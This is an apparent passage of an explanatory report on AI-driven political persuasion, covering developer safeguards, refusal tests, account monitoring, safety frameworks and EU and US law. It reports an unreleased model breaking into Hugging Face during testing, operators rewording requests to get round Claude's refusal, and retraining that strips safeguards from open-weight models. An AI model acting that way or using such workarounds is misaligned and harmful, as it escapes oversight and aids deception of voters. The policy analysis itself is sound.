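A usage policy sets out what customers may not do and gives the developer grounds to close the accounts of customers who break it. A developer writing rules on politics can ban either a subject or a kind of behaviour.

Anthropic has moved from prohibiting political campaigning altogether towards prohibiting specific abuses. In 2024 its ban included promoting a candidate and asking for votes or donations, and that May it expanded its rules to cover voter targeting, impersonation and influence campaigns. By April 2026 it counted requests to create campaign content as legitimate, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The rules listed there prohibit deceptive campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence politics, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about how to vote. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated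 Preparedness Framework* (2025) still mentioned restrictions on using the company's tools for political campaigning or lobbying.

A ban on campaigning is easier to enforce than a ban on deception, because a request for a campaign leaflet is usually easy to recognize. But banning campaigning also denies help to an honest candidate who can't afford a speechwriter. A ban on deception lets that candidate use the model, but to enforce it the developer has to know whether the people named in a post exist, which may not be clear from the request. Anthropic's newer policy therefore depends more on investigating how people use what the model writes.

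### Refusals

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested this with 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. A model could fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one.

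A model that scores perfectly on a test may still make errors in use. When a test finds no failures in *n* randomly chosen cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 300 legitimate requests, that is 1%. A model that wrongly refuses 1% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of refusing none of the 300, but would refuse about 10,000 in every million.

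The scores were lower for longer conversations. Anthropic simulated the steps an influence operation might take over several turns, such as creating fake personas, and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. An operator can also try again. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts against a model with a 94% success rate would produce at least one failure with a probability of

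1 − 0.94<sup>10</sup> ≈ 46%

The attempts would not be independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse a similar one. Anthropic also adds monitoring and standing instructions when it releases a model, so the failure rate in use may be lower.

These tests measure how well a model recognises misuse that the testers could recognise from the text. They provide little evidence about the Kenyan template, because a tester who saw only the request could not have told whether it was misuse or legitimate use. Real operators also change their wording. The people behind the Malaysian election platform asked for a dossier that Claude identified as political defamation. Anthropic acknowledges that after Claude refused, they negotiated milder language and kept working towards the same result.

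A company's tests and outside tests can also give different impressions. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations in which Costello and colleagues asked it to, and changed beliefs more than any other model in the table. Anthropic's near-perfect scores come from testing other Claude models on election rules, which most conspiracy theories do not break. The results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the company's figures might expect Claude to refuse much more often than it did.

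### Watching accounts and sharing what they reveal

An account's activity over weeks can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from any single request. One invented headline could be for a novel, but the operator in Bangladesh requested headlines and stories in fixed batches, using a program called "fake_news_3.py". Anthropic uses automated classifiers to find possible violations, and its investigators then look at the wider pattern of activity. After banning that operator, Anthropic built detection methods based on the operation's behavior because it expected the operator to return.

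This is also targeting by semantic content, because the company selects people by the meaning of what they write, so it has the same difficulty with rare targets. If 1,000 of 10 million accounts belong to influence operators, and a classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts, only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to operators. Investigators can correct these errors before anyone loses an account, but they have to examine the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong to do so.

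Account-level detection works best against careless people. Three Iranian state-aligned operators hid their location to use Claude, which is blocked in Iran, but repeatedly told the model where they worked and what their jobs were. More careful operators could reveal much less and spread their work over many accounts, as the operator in Bangladesh did with 29, so that each account shows only part of the pattern. Detection also takes time. The French agency had published almost 9,000 articles on its fake news sites by the time Anthropic described them.

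Once a developer identifies an operation, it can share indicators such as website addresses, social media accounts and hosting details with other companies. This helps because each company sees a different part of the operation. Anthropic could see the French agency writing its articles, while X could see the accounts that spread them. A single technical detail, such as the French sites' shared hosting, can also expose a whole network without anyone judging each article.

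Indicators are less useful once an operator sets up new sites and accounts. Other companies can also do little with them when the outlet is a real media organization. When Anthropic banned the four people working for Russian state media, they lost access to its models, but the broadcasters still had their editors and audiences.

### Requiring accuracy

A developer could avoid judging users' intentions by requiring a model to be accurate with everyone. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, an instruction to be accurate reduced the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory from 11.9 points to 4.55 but had no detectable effect on debunking. One reason for the difference is that 91% of the theories people chose were rated false, so the instruction mainly hindered the side with less evidence.

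The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations the model did not promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If *x* is the average effect in the other 85.2%, then

0.852 × *x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

which gives *x* ≈ 7.8. So when the model did promote the theory, it was about 4 points less persuasive than before, and the conversations in which it would not do so removed about another 3. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to comply, but by this calculation that explains slightly less than half of it. The rest came from the model making a weaker case.

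The remaining 7.8 points show the limit of this method. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice researchers call paltering. Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting the theory raised belief by about 5 points. A fact-checker examining each claim separately would find little to object to.

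The researchers also wrote the instruction themselves, and a propagandist would leave it out. The preference for accuracy is a safeguard only if it comes from the developer's training, as it apparently does in GPT-5.2. Such training hinders some legitimate uses. A novelist may want a convincing speech for a character who believes the moon landing was faked, and a teacher may want one for students to critique. To allow these requests, the model would have to distinguish them from attempts to deceive, which is part of the problem the accuracy rule was meant to avoid.

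Rules that require accuracy don't stop people from using a model to select targets or damaging material. A model that finds lonely people in a database or embarrassing emails among stolen files is most dangerous when its results are correct. Accuracy rules also don't stop an influence operation from using a thousand fake accounts to post only true statements.

### Models that run without supervision

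All these measures are weakest against open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone can download such a model and run it privately, so the developer has no account to ban or conversation to monitor. Users can also retrain the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove any safeguards trained into it. If the developer later discovers misuse, it cannot take back the copies.

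In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training could make a small open model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model. With a reward model picking their replies, the open models had an average persuasive effect of about 9.6 points, compared with 9.8 for commercial models without one. An operator turned away by commercial developers would therefore have lost almost no persuasive effect by switching to these open models. Commercial models have improved since then, so the loss may be larger now, but open models have improved too.

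Some operators already run models on their own computers. The phone surveillance system in Mali used a model on the intelligence service's computers to write its dossiers, and the Chinese user whose plan ChatGPT refused also described running local models. Someone with stolen files has a strong reason to keep them away from a company that might read the requests. But a journalist with leaked documents and a hospital that wants to search its patients' records have the same reason, and banning open-weight models would take away their most private way of using AI.

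Removing a model's persuasive ability before release also seems difficult. Developers can leave some specialised material, such as instructions for making weapons, out of the training data. But models seem to persuade mainly by providing relevant information, so removing this ability might also make them worse at explaining things.

Safeguards on commercial models can be worthwhile even though operators can switch to open-weight models. An operator who switches may have to buy computers, maintain software and accept worse results, and some will not bother. Others can switch, so a developer cannot count every refusal as harm prevented. Preventing the remaining harm depends on measures that work whichever model the operator used, such as removing fake accounts and publishing corrections.

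### How company safety frameworks treat persuasion

The largest developers publish frameworks that explain which abilities could make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. The first version of OpenAI's framework listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. The new version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would handle them through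 its rules for how models behave, its limits on political use and its investigations of misuse. It also left persuasion out of its "research categories", which cover dangers that do not yet meet the criteria.

Much of the evidence supports OpenAI's position on severity. The effects of conversations mostly fade within months, the field experiment found a shift of about one percentage point, and no known influence operation has come close to causing harm through an AI model on the scale OpenAI considers severe. But measuring severity in deaths and dollars leaves out harm to elections. An election result also stands after misled voters change their minds, so the harm can be hard to remedy even if the persuasion wears off.

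Critics objected to the change. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, said that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised a separate change in the update, which removed the requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models. This also matters for persuasion because the 2025 experiments showed that further training can make a model considerably more persuasive. If OpenAI tracked persuasion again but tested only the original model, it could miss that increase.

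Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. The April 2026 version of Google's framework defines this level as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. If a model reached this level, Google would have to make a formal case that its safeguards were adequate before releasing the model to the public.

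Google labels the level "exploratory" and says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model at this level, because manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other dangers and society can defend itself. It argues that stricter security would hold back innovation too much. OpenAI made a similar argument about society's role, but used it to leave persuasion out of its framework.

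An advantage of Google's approach is that it requires continued measurement. A company representative told Axios (2025) that Google had developed new tests involving human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method in which researchers randomly assign people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI. They then measure changes in attitudes and behaviour.

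It is less clear what result would cross the threshold. Current models substantially change beliefs in conversations with paid participants, which might satisfy the first half of Google's definition. Whether that leads to severe harm depends on how many people an operator can reach and how long the effect lasts, which testing the model alone cannot measure. Google also considers whether other public models have the same ability with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI allows a similar adjustment for the risks it tracks, but only if it announces the change and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Each capable open-weight model therefore makes it easier for later developers to argue that their own releases add little risk.

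OpenAI's position may change again. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes two reasons, both concerning cybersecurity: an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI's Astra model had neared the highest threshold for hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 framework, which leaves persuasion out.

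## What do laws and governments do about it?

The European Union has the most detailed rules on using AI to target and persuade people. These rules restrict manipulation, unlabelled AI content and the use of sensitive data, but they exempt national security work and have little effect on foreign operators who ignore them. In the United States, most rules come from the states, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's. Some governments also want AI influence tools for themselves.

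### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans the uses of AI that lawmakers considered most harmful. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* says the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if all of its conditions are met. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's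 *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the European Commission's guidelines require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The ban does not require proof that the operator intended to manipulate anyone.

The harm condition probably excludes most political persuasion. The guidelines list financial, physical and psychological harm, and a voter misled by a chatbot into backing another candidate has not obviously suffered any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling people for political targeting could significantly affect them, as data protection law uses the term, without causing significant harm. The causal link would also be hard to establish, because an average shift of one percentage point, as in the eight-week field experiment, does not show which people changed their decision.

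Another part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Choosing whom to target can by itself bring a system close to this ban. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that picks out people in low-income postcodes and shows them advertisements for predatory financial products. A fraudster who used a model to find people who had just lost their jobs and offered them fake ones would probably break the same rule, but a campaign that sent the same people an accurate leaflet would not. Loneliness and grief are not on the list, so Article 5 would ban a system that exploited them only if it met the conditions of the general ban on manipulation.

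The Act prohibits using biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. This rule does not stop a company from inferring someone's politics from their posts, or presumably from a party poster in the background of a photo, although data protection law might.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It bars police from predicting that someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them, but an intelligence agency may be free to do so. This exemption would cover much of the surveillance that Anthropic described if a European agency carried it out.

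### What developers must assess

The EU also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to CSET, a Georgetown research centre, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

In the code, this term means the risk that a model will help someone use persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort what large groups, or people who make high-stakes decisions, believe or do. The code focuses most on conversations of several turns and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect. It also lists the ability to process text, images, audio and video as a possible source of risk.

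*GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories to the code in February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. So in Europe, OpenAI has agreed to assess a danger that its own safety framework no longer tracks. The code also requires testers to match the methods available to likely misusers, which can include further training.

It is less clear what developers should test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories was still discussing at its third meeting how to define realistic scenarios. Until they agree, two companies could measure quite different things and both report that they had assessed manipulation. For the period after a release, the code sets deadlines for telling the authorities about deaths, serious cyberattacks and breaches of fundamental rights, but it has no separate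 category for election interference.

### When an inference counts as sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal traits such as political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. A model can infer such traits from data that do not mention them, so the reach of the prohibition depends on whether "reveal" includes inference.

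The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this prohibition broadly. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that made officials publish declarations of their interests, and held that the stricter rules applied because publishing a partner's name could indirectly reveal an official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court added that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

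Inferred traits therefore count as sensitive data under European law, and wrong inferences seem to count too. One model correctly inferred the preferred party of 40% of Australian volunteers from the Facebook advertisements they saw. If European law had applied, running the model would probably have counted as processing sensitive data about the other 60% too, even though it got their party wrong.

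Another exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. It may cover a post saying "I'm voting Green", but not political views that a model has deduced from someone's holiday photos. The exception is narrow. In 2024 the court held that Meta could not use other data about the privacy activist Max Schrems's sexual orientation for advertising just because he had mentioned it at a public event.

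The GDPR's list of sensitive traits leaves out many that a persuader might want to use, such as a low income or fear of losing a job. The worker whose photo of a cleared desk put her on a campaign's list would still have rights, such as the right to object to direct marketing, and the campaign would have to tell her that it held her data. A covert operator would not tell her, so she would not know to object.

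### Political advertising after Meta and Google left

The EU has stricter rules for political advertising. A regulation on its transparency and targeting took effect on 10 October 2025. According to Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA*, it requires disclosures and record-keeping and limits targeting. An advertiser may use personal data to target people online only if it was collected from them directly and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation also forbids profiling people with sensitive data to target these advertisements. A party therefore may not scrape people's posts, infer their worries and aim paid advertisements at them.

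Google and Meta, the largest sellers of online advertising, chose to withdraw from political advertising in the EU instead of complying with its regulation. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta on 25 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Extensive regulation kills digital political advertising in EU* (2025). Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* reports that Meta objected mainly to the targeting provisions.

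Researchers in Cyprus still found the advertisements when they searched the platforms' advertising libraries for the names of parties and of 753 candidates in the country's 2026 parliamentary election (Carolan, 2026, *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*).

| Platform | Its policy | Political advertisements found |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Banned in the EU since 2025 | At least 2,457 |
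| TikTok | Banned worldwide since 2019 | 887, from 67 advertisers |
| Google | Banned in the EU since 2025 | 15, from one advertiser |

A search for names misses advertisements that mention no party or candidate, so the true numbers may be higher. Many of the advertisements on Meta came from the candidates' official accounts, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta asked buyers whether an advertisement was political but did not check whether the buyer was a candidate. Google checked advertisers' identities, and the researchers thought this had kept most political advertisers out.

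Meta removed less than 1% of the advertisements while they were running. After meeting the researchers, it issued 687 takedown notices in 30 hours. Its previous record for a single day was about four. The research took two people about a month each, so a company of Meta's size could have found the advertisements itself.

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* argues that the withdrawal also helps Germany's AfD and other far-right parties, because mainstream parties relied more on paid advertising and platforms still spread polarising posts free of charge. This is plausible, but parties' results also depend on many other things. The loss to researchers is more certain, as Google deleted seven years of records of European political advertisements, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025).

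### Labels for AI-made content

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires people to disclose several uses of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the article applies, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table applies these rules to practices like those in earlier cases, assuming an audience in the EU.

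| Practice | What Article 50 requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that texts voters | Its provider must design it to tell people that it is AI | It need not reveal instructions to favour a candidate |
| An AI-made video of a real politician | The campaign or other user of the AI system must label it | Purely personal, non-professional use is exempt |
| AI-written news about politics | The publisher must label it | No label if a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
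| A private message that AI drafts and a person reviews and sends | Nothing | – |

The exception for reviewed text applies only if the reviewer at least checks the facts, not just the grammar, and the public can find out who is responsible and how to contact them. An honest newspaper that uses AI to draft or translate articles can meet both conditions and publish without a label, but a network of fake news sites would usually fail both.

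The European Commission also wants AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they act. This would be more useful against influence operations than a notice that an account is automated, since these operations usually deceive people about who is behind the account. But an ordinary assistant that covertly persuades its users, as in the eight-week experiment, could still comply fully with Article 50, since everyone in that experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot.

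Foreign operators have the same duties if they direct their material at people in the EU, but they are the least likely to obey. Platforms that only host the material have no duty under Article 50 to label it, although the European Commission encourages them to keep existing labels. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections.

Developers must also put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, which could help a platform recognise AI content even when the person posting it doesn't disclose it. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) says that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It is too early to know how many of these marks survive copying and editing.

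### State laws and the First Amendment

By 2025 more than half of American states had laws on deceptive AI-made media in elections. Some require a disclaimer and others prohibit certain material close to a vote. In Texas, one of the first states to pass such a law, it has been a crime since 2019 to make a deceptive deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate. The fake video about James Talarico appeared 14 days before the 2026 election, so the law may well cover it. But if a Russia-linked group made the video, as Graphika's researchers think, Texas has little chance of prosecuting anyone.

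In 2024 California passed two laws on deceptive election content. One required large platforms to remove or label certain content of this kind. The other let people sue over it and required parodies to carry a prominent label. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement using an imitation of her voice, challenged both laws in court. A federal judge struck them down in August 2025. The judge ruled that the law on platforms conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The judge found that the other law violated the First Amendment, which protects political speech, including much that is false.

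A law confined to knowing lies about when and where to vote would have a better chance of surviving in court, because it would restrict less legitimate speech. But it would not cover most of the AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms. The platform X has also challenged a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, so other states cannot assume that similar laws will survive.

### Do labels and training weaken persuasion?

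There is little evidence that people respond differently to written arguments when they know AI made them, although disclosure laws are based on the assumption that they will. A label made no significant difference in the experiment with 1,601 Americans described earlier. In the eight-week study, the chatbots that argued openly shifted views by 21 percentage points among people who knew they were talking to AI.

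Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people in the United States and Britain rated headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when the headlines were labelled as AI-written. The label had this effect on both true and false headlines, even those written by people. A label that makes people doubt true reports as much as false ones does not help them tell the two apart.

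Labeling a deepfake video may reduce its harm without removing it. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested warnings on a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The warnings helped, but many people still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

The compliance rate also matters. Suppose 20% of political videos are AI-made and 27% of those carry a label, the rate among AI advertisements in the October midterm count. About 15% of unlabelled videos are then AI-made, so viewers can infer very little from a missing label. If 95% of AI-made videos were labelled, that figure would fall to about 1%. Viewers could then reasonably trust unlabelled videos, but they would also be more likely to believe the few remaining fakes.

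Teaching people about persuasion also has limits. In a YouTube study by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, short videos about manipulative techniques such as scapegoating made viewers about 5% better at recognising them. The study tested recognition within about a day and did not measure whether viewers became harder to persuade. Such lessons may also help less against chatbots, because people would have to check dozens of plausible claims in one conversation.

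Specific corrections have worked better than general labels, which don't rebut particular claims. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a rebuttal more than undid the effect of a model's false claims.

### Who watches for foreign interference

The United States ended or cut back much of its work to counter foreign influence in 2025. In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, halted its work on election disinformation. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, the successor to the Global Engagement Center. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its main functions to other offices.

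Supporters of the closures said this work had led officials to pressure platforms over Americans' lawful speech. That concern is legitimate, because an agency cannot easily study a foreign campaign without also looking at the citizens who repeat its claims. But an agency can publish evidence that a foreign state is behind a network without having anyone's posts removed.

Companies and private researchers now do much of the public investigation of influence operations. Graphika traced the Talarico video, NewsGuard tested how chatbots responded to it, and Anthropic and OpenAI published most of the cases in earlier sections. These groups can investigate quickly, but they cannot intercept foreign communications or impose sanctions, and a company can stop publishing its findings at any time.

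European governments have kept their agencies for countering foreign influence operations. France's VIGINUM, part of the prime minister's security secretariat, looks for foreign digital interference and publishes its technical findings. In 2025 it described 77 operations by Storm-1516, the group that Graphika linked to the Talarico video. Sweden has a Psychological Defence Agency, and the EU's diplomatic service tracks foreign manipulation across the bloc. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to help governments share what they find.

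### Governments that want the same tools

The American military also wants to use AI for influence abroad. The Intercept obtained a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The command wanted AI agents that could collect online material, analyse it and respond with messages that support its objectives and "suppress dissenting arguments". It also wanted to test campaigns on simulated people and on models of whole societies.

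One item on the list is a clear case of targeting by semantic content. The command wanted software that would access the profiles, networks and systems of people who try to discredit its messages, then use the information it collected to write a message for each critic. Such critics could include journalists and researchers as well as enemy propagandists.

In *Channeling Augustus*, published by the think tank CSIS, Erol Yayboke makes a case for offensive use. He argues that people who focus on what AI can write neglect the choice of whom to address and when. He wants AI agents to find the important sources in a closed online environment, follow what people discuss there and suggest where and when to send a message. Humans would verify the sources and keep control at several points. His limits include bans on domestic use and on content that encourages harm to civilians. Yayboke is also chief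 operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, an AI company, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

This argument fits the evidence that selection can help where tailoring adds little. The claim that America needs such a system because its rivals have one is less convincing. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses". But most of the exposed campaigns found few real readers, and mass American messaging would do nothing about the few that reached people through news outlets or radio.

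Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that offensive and defensive uses rely on the same technology, so calling a system defensive does not limit what it can do. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, doubts that such a system would work. He points to a network of fake accounts run by US Central Command that gained few followers and embarrassed the Pentagon when researchers exposed it in 2022. He also worries that officers who know little about a country will rely on a model whose output matches what they want to hear.

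Special Operations Command replied that people would oversee its AI systems and that its online operations do not target the American public. But human oversight does not guarantee restraint. The Intercept notes that the Pentagon secretly disparaged a Chinese Covid vaccine on social media, in a campaign that Reuters uncovered in 2024. People ran that campaign after a general pressed for it.

### Where international law is unsettled

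International law has no general ban on propaganda. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers", so a foreign government does not break the law merely by trying to persuade another country's voters. The treaty also requires states to prohibit propaganda for war and incitement to national, racial or religious hatred, although some states, including the United States, have entered reservations to that requirement.

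The main limit is the rule against intervening in another state's internal affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention. Changing the vote count would be coercive, but openly endorsing a candidate would not. Lawyers disagree about whether covert lies are coercive. Some argue that large-scale deception takes away voters' ability to choose, while others reply that a misled voter still chooses. Philosophers have a similar dispute about when influence becomes manipulation.

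A government could instead argue that an operation violated its sovereignty. France and the Netherlands treat sovereignty as a rule that states can break by digital means. Britain has rejected a separate rule of this kind for cyber operations. Even on the French and Dutch view, it is unclear whether fake accounts that damage no computers and disrupt no public service would break the rule.

The victim must also show that a state was responsible. A government's responsibility for a contractor's work generally depends on whether it instructed, directed or controlled that work. Anthropic could not identify the customer behind the French agency's articles about Congo, and a government with no better evidence would struggle to bring a claim. It could still respond with measures that are lawful without proof of state responsibility, such as expelling diplomats.

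The law of war expressly permits misinformation as a ruse against an enemy. Andrew Lohn, a former White House official, told The Intercept that he would not worry much if foreign soldiers wrongly expected a helicopter raid on Wednesday instead of a boat raid on Tuesday. The same law prohibits threats whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. It provides much less guidance on misleading civilians about other matters, such as a vaccine.

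### Capability, conduct or distribution

Lawmakers disagree about whether to regulate what models can do, how people use them, or how the output reaches an audience, and the EU regulates all three to some extent.

Regulating capability means acting before a model is released. This is attractive because there are few leading developers, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The EU did this for another kind of harm in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) banned systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Developers can usually recognise such images from the output, even if consent takes more checking, but they cannot recognise manipulative messages in the same way. A strict limit on persuasive ability would also restrict beneficial uses.

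Rules on conduct avoid this problem. Laws against fraud, blackmail, hidden foreign funding and lies about polling dates apply whether the offender used GPT-6, an open-weight model or a team of human writers, and they don't restrict honest campaigners. But enforcing them requires finding the offender and bringing them to court, and the second step is usually impossible when the operator is in St Petersburg or Tehran.

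Most of the exposed influence operations failed at distribution, and platforms have offices and revenue in the countries whose laws they must follow. A platform can remove a fake account or verify an advertiser without deciding whether AI wrote the message. The comparison between Google and Meta in Cyprus suggests that identity checks can work. But a dissident may need the same anonymity as a propagandist, and a government that can order platforms to restrict propaganda may also restrict its critics.

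Rules on distribution also have no effect on an intelligence service that reads exiles' posts or a thief who searches stolen mail, because neither has to distribute anything. Data protection law could limit how much material they find, but it exempts national security and thieves ignore it.
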